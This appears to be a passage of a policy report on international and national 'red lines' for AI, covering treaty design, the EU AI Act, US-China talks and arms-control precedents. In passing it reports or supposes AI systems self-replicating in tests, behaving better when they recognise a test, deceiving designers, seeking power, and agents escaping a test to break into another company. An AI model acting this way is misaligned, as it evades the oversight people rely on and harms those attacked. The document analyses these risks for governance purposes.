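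The exemption answers most of Sacks's objection, but not for companies just above the limit. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $600 million, just over California's limit, would spend 3.3 percent. A law could narrow this gap by having the government pay for the tests or by setting fees in proportion to revenue. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to check the details of their proposals, but it doesn't show that the tests are useless.

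Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and outside audits but doubts they would have "teeth", because a reluctant company could write a report that satisfies the rules but reveals little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Their bill would draw a red line, whereas Amodei's plan lets developers continue once their safeguards are good enough.

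### The dispute over state laws

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. A Senate draft from September would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. However, under an explanation published in November by Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, more protective state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

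If a weak federal law replaced the state laws, developers could have fewer duties than they do now. Amodei therefore wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they comply with every safety rule, which is the opposite of the bargain in California's Senate Bill 813.

The White House has resisted state laws as well. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had been major factors in their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November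 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that the new majority's plans for AI are still unclear and that the states may act first.

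## How is an international red line drawn?

To draw a red line, states must decide what it forbids, whom it binds, what evidence would show that someone has crossed it, and what happens if someone does. The two main proposals for AI, both from scientists and campaigners, deal mostly with what to forbid. Neither is precise enough to serve as the text of a treaty.

### The two main proposals

In March 2024, AI scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on extreme risks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits:

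- **Replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps. This includes building other systems that are at least as capable.
- **Power-seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- **Weapons:** no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
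- **Cyberattack:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The last limit protects the other four, because tests are of little use if a system can hide what it can do. On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

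The second proposal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its organisers are the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It launched with more than 200 individual signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates and 9 former heads of state or ministers, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The number later passed 300. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that their chief executives did not.

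The signed text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* specifies no red lines. Its website lists ten examples without endorsing any of them. Six concern uses of AI, including nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the impersonation of humans. The other four concern the systems themselves: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

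The organisers want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. The Call asked governments to reach an agreement, with enforcement already working, by the end of 2026. Under the organisers' suggested timetable, however, the treaty would come later. By that date, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

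Even that looked distant in November 2026. A UN committee split 79 to 57 over a draft on the UN's role in discussing AI (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The Paris Call, a declaration that six countries and ten AI companies signed that month, set no shared limits on risk, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

### A use, a behaviour or a capability?

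Negotiators can address the same danger by banning a use of AI, a behaviour or a capability. If the danger is AI that impersonates people, a ban on the use forbids anyone from directing a system to pose as a real person, even though the system could do it. A ban on the behaviour requires developers to build systems that never claim to be human, whatever a user tells them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* adds that such a system must also withstand jailbreaks. A ban on the capability would forbid anyone from building a system that can imitate a human convincingly.

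A ban on a use preserves the most benefits, but the authorities have to catch each offender. A ban on a capability avoids that problem, because nobody can misuse a system that doesn't exist, but it rules out harmless uses, such as a synthetic voice for someone who has lost their own. A ban on a behaviour would keep the harmless uses and stop the rest, but developers can't yet make their systems comply with it reliably.

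The Beijing statement mixes these approaches. A model that could carry out a damaging cyberattack crosses its line even if it never does so, whereas a model that could seize power crosses the line only if it tries. The Global Call lists self-replication as a behaviour, yet its example would prohibit developing any system "capable of" it. A developer that trained such a model but prevented it from replicating would still break that prohibition, even though the behaviour never occurred.

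### Who has to obey, and who has to prove it?

A ban on a use of AI binds everyone who might use a system that way. For nuclear launch that means a few governments, but for impersonation it means anyone with a phone. Bans on behaviours and capabilities mainly bind developers, and are easier to police because there are far fewer developers than users.

The organisers of the Global Call suggest that each state make companies obey a treaty by licensing advanced systems, requiring safety audits and imposing severe penalties. They also suggest that an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, independently check compliance.

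The Beijing scientists also propose a way to pressure countries that stay out. A country's developers could sell abroad only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met the common standard. This could work well against a company that depends on exports, but it would do little about a military laboratory, which has no foreign customers.

Regulators could act only after a violation or require proof of safety beforehand. Both proposals lean towards requiring proof, because some violations would be irreversible. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later IDAIS meeting, would have developers show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross the lines.

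Drawing a red line includes deciding how much proof of compliance is enough. The Beijing statement mentions three very different standards: rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. Many developers already run tests, but nobody can prove mathematically that a large language model will never help with a weapon. *AI governance through global red lines* concedes that developers probably cannot show that such models will stay within the lines. It proposes that regulators require them to show this anyway, just as regulators require an extremely low probability of failure from a nuclear plant before anyone knows how to build one that meets the standard.

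The burden red lines impose depends heavily on how much proof regulators demand that a model won't cross them. If regulators demand near certainty, banning a behaviour effectively bans today's language models. If they accept good test results, the ban is much less burdensome but resembles the safety frameworks that companies already have. Supporters who promise that red lines won't affect ordinary AI are assuming the weaker standard, at least for now.

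The consequences of crossing a red line also have to suit the danger. A fine may deter a company from passing off its chatbot as a person, but if a system is spreading out of control, someone has to stop it before imposing any penalty. The Global Call's example about shutdown is worth including because enforcing several of the other limits would depend on being able to switch a system off.

### Why "none" is easier to keep than "some"

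The economist Thomas Schelling argued that limits between enemies hold best at conspicuous points, which each side can recognise and expect the other to recognise. One of his examples is poison gas, which the European powers did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. They had signed a protocol against it in 1925, but Schelling did not think the protocol explained their restraint. The protocol gave them a rule they could choose to keep, and the only penalty for breaking it was retaliation.

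The "no gas" rule was also simple, so it needed no negotiation. In a passage that the blog Isegoria reprints in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling imagines alternatives, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only in defence. Some of these might have been sensible, but "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, which enemies would struggle to settle in the middle of a war.

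Schelling's best-known example is the non-use of nuclear weapons. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling observed that nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Britain did not use one in the Falklands, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, even though neither Argentina nor the Afghan resistance could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

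The size of the explosions does not fully explain it either. By about 1960, some nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners saw no reason to treat these small weapons differently from conventional ones. But governments still treated all nuclear weapons as a separate category. In the lecture passage in Isegoria's *The most spectacular event of the past half century* (2026), Schelling says that much of their uniqueness comes from people perceiving them as unique.

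AI has a few such points: whether a person or a machine orders a nuclear launch, whether a chatbot admits that it is a machine, and whether a developer publishes a model's weights. Even these distinctions can be unclear. For example, an officer who has five minutes to accept or reject an AI system's recommendation is formally in charge, but may in practice only approve what the machine has decided.

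Most of the dangers are matters of degree. Four of the five Beijing limits depend on a word such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently", so two governments could accept the same wording and still disagree about nearly every actual system. Training compute can be given an exact limit, but the danger doesn't rise suddenly at 10^26 operations.

States might establish a compute limit as a red line by treating it as one, as they did with nuclear weapons, but that convention took decades to develop. Better training methods let developers achieve the same capability with less compute each year, so states would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would argue again each time about where to set it.

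A red line is especially hard to draw for self-improvement because developers already use AI to write code for their next models, and a complete ban would require them to stop. In September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect asked governments in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "until it can be done safely". Governments would set a common threshold and have independent experts verify it. Earlier that month, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had also called for common limits and independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports. The limit in the statement is a conditional commitment because it ends once the work can be done safely, even though two of the organisations asking for it are also behind the Global Call. A conditional limit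 may be the most they can ask for when the activity is already under way.

### Turning one red line into treaty text

Self-replication is a better candidate for a strict rule. *AI governance through global red lines* considers it easier to define than power-seeking, since copying involves identifiable actions and results. Suppose negotiators start from the sentence "no AI may replicate itself without human approval". They might arrive at something like this:

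1. **Definition.** An AI system replicates itself if it starts a working copy of itself, or of a system with similar or greater abilities, without approval from both its operator and the owner of the computer on which the copy runs.
2. **Threshold.** One such copy is a violation. A developer may not release a system that makes any in the official test.
3. **Test.** Inspectors place the system in a sealed imitation of the internet, with the tools that its users will have. They run 500 trials in which an unapproved copy would help it complete its task.
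4. **Responsible party.** The developer is responsible for systems that it runs or sells access to. Anyone who runs published weights is responsible for that copy. Each state must enforce these duties on its territory.
5. **Consequence.** The responsible party shuts down the system and every known copy, and informs the other states within 24 hours. Nobody may use the system again. A state that fails to enforce the rule loses access to the other states' markets for its AI products.

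The definition doesn't cover operators who want the system to spread. A criminal could rent servers, approve every copy and stay within the rule. The definition also leaves open whether each copy needs its own approval. Online services routinely start extra copies of a model when they are busy, so operators need a standing approval. But an operator could then sign one approval for unlimited copies and never review it.

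To narrow this gap, negotiators could do what *AI governance through global red lines* recommends and first agree on what is clearly allowed and clearly banned, then work through the cases in between. Extra copies on a company's own servers would be allowed, and copies on hacked computers would be banned. A harder case is an AI agent that is given a job and a budget and rents a second server to run another copy of itself. The definition also doesn't cover serious behaviour that involves no copying. Agents that escape a test and break into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would not violate this article unless they also copied themselves.

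The **threshold** is conspicuous because it allows no copies at all. However, the **test** cannot prove that a system will never make a copy. If a system makes none in 500 independent trials, inspectors can be 95 percent confident only that its copying rate is below about 0.6 percent, since a system with that rate would still pass about one time in twenty (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a system that faced similar situations a million times in real use would make about 6,000 copies. The danger could be greater than calculated if the system recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or if its users later gave it better tools.

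The rule on the **responsible party** doesn't cover thieves or states that never joined. It also lets a company avoid responsibility for what other people's copies of its model do by publishing the weights. Negotiators could hold the original developer responsible for every later copy, but few companies would then risk publishing a powerful model. Some governments would welcome that, while others rely on open models and would probably refuse to sign.

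The **consequence** can be applied only to copies that somebody can find. It may also discourage honest reporting, since a developer that reports one accidental copy loses the whole product. States could reduce the penalty for prompt reports, though this would weaken deterrence somewhat. It is also unclear whether the ban on using "the system" again covers a model that the developer has retrained to fix the fault. If it does, one accident could rule out a whole line of later models. If it doesn't, the developer only has to stop until it has made the repair, which turns the red line into a conditional commitment.

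### Objections to red lines

One objection is that the proposals are too vague. When the Global Call launched, Transformer pointed out that it did not say what the lines should be. The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should define them together. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA and a lead organiser, agreed that concrete lines were the next step and said he had just run a workshop to decide which lines should come first.

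Vagueness helped the organisers build a large coalition. They also chose not to centre the text on human extinction, because they thought that focus would keep most heads of state and organisations from signing. They have since reported that participants in six workshops independently raised the same six areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Such a list is useful for setting an agenda, but people who agree that cyberattack is dangerous may still disagree about which systems to ban. A year after the launch, the organisers requested a threshold in their statement on self-improvement but still gave no value for it.

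Critics also argue that AI systems have already crossed some of the lines. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) raised this possibility within days of the Beijing meeting. The case is now stronger, at least for cyberattack, because OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with a rule that no system should be able to carry out seriously harmful attacks on its own. On self-replication, researchers have shown that models can copy themselves in a test, but supporters of the Call reply that this is far from spreading across the internet at scale.

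*AI governance through global red lines* answers more generally that the safety standard should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can currently achieve. On this view, a system that fails the standard is a reason to change the system. That is a fair reply about what the rule should be, but a line is harder to defend once existing products have crossed it. Governments would have to order those products off the market or move the line to allow them. If they moved it, they would replace "none" with "some" and lose the simplicity that Schelling valued.

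A third objection is that a list of bans covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, and may suggest that everything else is allowed. The Beijing scientists called their list non-exhaustive and planned to extend it at later meetings. States could do the same through a framework convention, a treaty that sets up common institutions first and leaves specific rules for later. Amending a treaty can take years, though, which may be too slow if a new capability arrives in months.

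Some critics would therefore ban superintelligence itself, because they doubt that separate rules about weapons or copying could restrain a system far more capable than people. Supporters of the Call reply that a limit on self-improvement would stop developers before they built such a system. Whether it would depends on how self-improvement is defined. If the limit covered only changes made without human approval, a company could have a person sign off on each change its AI system proposed, and the research might go almost as fast as before.

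The Global Call's shutdown example covers unforeseen dangers better than a longer list would. It applies to any system that people can no longer control, whatever the system is doing, so nobody has to predict the particular harm. But someone still has to notice that people have lost control while the off switch still works.

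## Which red lines for AI have governments accepted?

The European Union bans certain uses of AI and can fine companies that break the bans. No other group of states has accepted a legally binding red line written for AI. Governments have signed several recommendations and declarations, but neither the United States nor China joined the 2026 ones. Those two countries have discussed limits with each other, mostly on weapons, but put very little in writing.

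Of the instruments below, only the AI Act is law.

| Instrument | Limit | Who accepted it | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Bans on listed uses, such as social scoring | 27 EU states | All states outside the EU |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | No social scoring or mass surveillance | 193 member states | United States, then outside UNESCO |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China | Russia |
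| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | 35 states | United States, China |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | AI must remain under human control | 20 states and the European Commission | United States, China, UK, France, Japan, India |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No shared limit on risk | 6 states and 10 companies | United States, China, Google, Meta |
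| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | United States and China, by the US account | All other states |

### The European Union's bans

The AI Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025:

- manipulating people by deceptive or subliminal means in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm
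- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them or their personality
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as a face, to infer someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation
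- identifying people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions

A foreign company has to obey these bans if it sells its system in the EU. The largest fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.4 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law on frontier developers.

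Most of the bans have conditions. Social scoring is illegal only if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life. A council could not refuse a family a nursery place because of the parents' posts on social media, but a bank may score loan applicants on how they repaid earlier loans. Police may use real-time identification to look for a kidnapped child, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes, normally after a judge or an independent authority approves it. In Schelling's terms, these are rules of "some", and they can work because the EU has regulators and courts to decide unclear cases.

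The EU has since extended the list with an amending law that bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

None of the bans covers an AI system that copies itself, carries out cyberattacks or helps someone make a biological weapon. Those dangers fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which leave developers to set their own limits. One likely reason for the difference is that legislators could see the banned practices, or something close to them, in existing products. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

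In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. The treaty requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but it sets no red lines itself.

### UNESCO's recommendation

The limits with the most supporters are also among the vaguest. In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. They agreed that people should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, or hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Members must report what they have done to follow the recommendation, but they face no penalty if they do nothing.

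China was among the states that adopted the recommendation, although its government runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. The recommendation doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government can say its cameras are for crime prevention and claim to comply. The EU's bans are narrower and make it much clearer to a company what it may not do.

The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

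### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, stress that this was not a formal agreement. Neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it.

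The statement therefore required neither country to give up much, and both have good reason to keep to it. It is also narrow, since either country could still use AI to watch for incoming missiles, and a false alarm from that system might persuade a person to launch.

Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022, which left Russia as the main absentee. Presidents Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin could have changed that when they met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. They reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the subjects of their joint declaration as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, not AI. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'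 from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its parties told a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus, in time for a review conference in November 2026. The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

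Many states favour a two-part rule for autonomous weapons. It would ban those that nobody could use lawfully, such as weapons whose effects a commander cannot predict, and restrict the rest, for instance by limiting how long they operate and over what area.

The states disagree about which weapons to ban. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that are lethal, operate without any human control throughout the task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and extend their own abilities by learning. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a drone that its commander can recall would be legal however many targets it chose for itself, and a government could support the ban while giving up almost nothing.

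In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Five states, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. Decisions in the Geneva talks on these weapons need consensus, so either country can block a text alone.

The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross had asked states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026, but the experts had no mandate to negotiate one. Even a new protocol adopted at the review conference would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it, so no ban could be in force by the end of the year.

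Governments have also tried summits outside the UN. At a February 2026 summit in Spain on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), 35 of the 85 states present signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, Asia Financial reports. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

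Requiring human responsibility for a weapon is a weaker commitment than requiring human control over it, because a commander can be answerable for a weapon that picked its own target. The signatories also agreed to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to disclose.

Support for these declarations has fallen. About 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest document at each of the two earlier summits. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even ones that were not legally binding. Tension between the United States and Europe also made some countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments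 want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not.

### The Call for Control

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission put their names to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The call remained open to others, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

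The signatories declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They ask companies to accept mandatory testing with independent evaluators before release, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

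That last idea is the closest any large group of governments has come to a shared conditional commitment on frontier AI. Reaching a capability threshold would trigger a meeting. The signatories did not propose any thresholds, say who would measure them, or decide what a meeting could do.

The timing of GPT-6 Astra's release shows how much those details matter. OpenAI released the model 27 days after first warning that it might have Critical cyberattack capability, and two days after confirming that rating. If a meeting took a month to arrange, it would have happened after the release whether the warning or the confirmation triggered it, unless OpenAI had also been required to delay the release until the meeting.

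Another obstacle is that the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, did not sign the call. Neither did China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The signatories could still act together as customers, for example by barring developers from selling untested models in their countries, but the call does not commit them to that.

### The Paris Call

France hosted the next attempt on 9 November, at a meeting with about 50 participants. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. All of these governments except France had already signed the Call for Control.

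The ten companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. President Emmanuel Macron listed two other priorities: sharing alerts after serious incidents and making developers take responsibility for their models. The companies also promised outside testing and ways to shut their models down.

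CeSIA, the French group that helped to organise the Global Call, says the declaration is too weak. The criticism is fair, because companies can promise to have an off switch and measure risk in a common way without any agreement on when to use the switch or how much risk is too much.

On this point the Paris Call is weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments, which it cites as groundwork. In those commitments, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere had all signed them, and the Paris Call gives these companies no stricter limit.

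The better argument for the Paris Call is that common tests have to come before common limits, because a shared threshold means little if two companies measure cyberattack ability differently. On that view, governments should judge the declaration by whether its signatories produce the tests and then attach a limit to the results.

### The United States and China

Most frontier developers work in the United States or China, so an agreement between the two governments would cover more of the danger than any of the declarations those governments declined to sign. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion shifted to politics and trade.

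The talks resumed because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it publicly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing the following month. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from "nonstate actors", and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue.

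American analysts disagree about what that dialogue should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place modest constraints on US capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both aims premature. They want experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making concessions, and would postpone red lines until the two countries trust each other more.

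Some proponents of AI red lines treat the statement on nuclear weapons as an example to follow. The statement worked because each country would have kept the limit anyway. It is a poor guide to limits on frontier models, since a country that stopped developing a dangerous model while its rival continued might fall behind. Such a limit would probably need a bargain in which each country agrees to stop if the other does.

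Before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump seemed to rule out any limits on AI. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him on 24 September: "I want to leave it exactly where it is". The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue would next meet by November. The White House also announced a channel for the US and Chinese governments to communicate about AI incidents.

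China's account of the talks was more general. Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Both governments did confirm the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

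A communication channel between the United States and China could become part of a conditional commitment if each side promised to use it after certain events, but the channel alone doesn't set a limit. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a useful test case because it involved an American company's agents and an American victim. A rule limited to cross-border attacks might not have required the United States to tell China anything.

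The governments had planned to settle the details in Shenzhen in November. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still describes them as having agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, with its scope and operation unclear. The White House had announced more than that in September.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him. He first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

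These versions differ a good deal. Suppose a general orders an attack by 1,000 drones, which then choose their own targets for six hours. The attack satisfies the last version because a human launched it, but it breaks the first because the drones made military decisions with no human involved. "Involved" is also a looser word than "control", which the 2024 statement used.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions, so it doesn't settle which version is right. Immediately after the summit, the United States had not published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s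 best option to contain chip row*.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The evidence for it is therefore mainly one official's description, and that official's government was presenting the agreement as a major achievement. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with the description but commits China to much less.

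Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions must be left to people. A general promise of human involvement would not prevent that. Liao wants the United States and China to work out specific scenarios in which an AI error could start or escalate a war.

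Trump added a second promise on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The day before, Trump had told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* reports. The two positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies with power over American companies but would accept a bargain with China. Such a bargain could cover most frontier developers without any of the institutions the Call for Control proposes. Other countries would then depend on limits they had not helped set.

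Competition over chips may make agreement harder. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the rivalry would not affect the understanding on military AI. That is plausible for a limit that requires little sacrifice from either side, but a limit on training would directly affect what they are competing for.

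### The deadline at the end of 2026

The Global Call gave governments 15 months to agree on red lines and put working enforcement in place. Governments have at least partly accepted several of its examples of possible limits. The EU enforces bans on social scoring and on some forms of surveillance, and the United States and China have both endorsed human control of nuclear weapons use.

Governments have done the least to restrict AI systems themselves. None of the instruments discussed here sets a common limit on models that can copy themselves, carry out serious cyberattacks or help people make weapons of mass destruction. The shutdown mechanisms promised in Paris come closest to addressing the Call's example about losing control, but they are voluntary and apply only to the companies that signed.

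In their timetable, the organisers asked only for a first step towards treaty negotiations by the end of 2026, which a group of willing states could take by itself. The Call for Control shows that such a group exists, but its members agreed to explore an institution and did not agree to negotiate prohibitions.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gave them one more chance to publish their guardrails before the deadline. Britain takes over the G20 presidency after that summit, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during its term.

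## What does the record of arms control show?

Rival states have limited their weapons many times since the First World War, and some of the limits held for decades. Limits held best where each side could see roughly what the other was building. Others failed because an outsider built what the members had given up, because a member cheated or left, or because the agreement ran out.

### The escalator clauses

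The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan by type of ship. Britain and the United States could each keep 150,000 tons of destroyers, for example, and Japan could keep 105,500. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so the three parties wanted to be able to exceed them if a country outside the limits began building warships.

Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text from NavWeaps) soon became known as the escalator clause. It let any of the three parties exceed its limits if it believed that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. That party had to state the increase and the reasons for it. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

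Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers, which put it 27 percent over its limit. The United States replied that it must "very reluctantly" do the same, and Japan announced that it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines to match, according to The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Nobody broke the treaty, and each government knew what the others were keeping, but Britain's decision raised the limits for all three. AI developers' exit clauses could set off a similar chain of responses, since a company that lowers its safeguards in response to a careless rival gives the next company a reason to lower its own.

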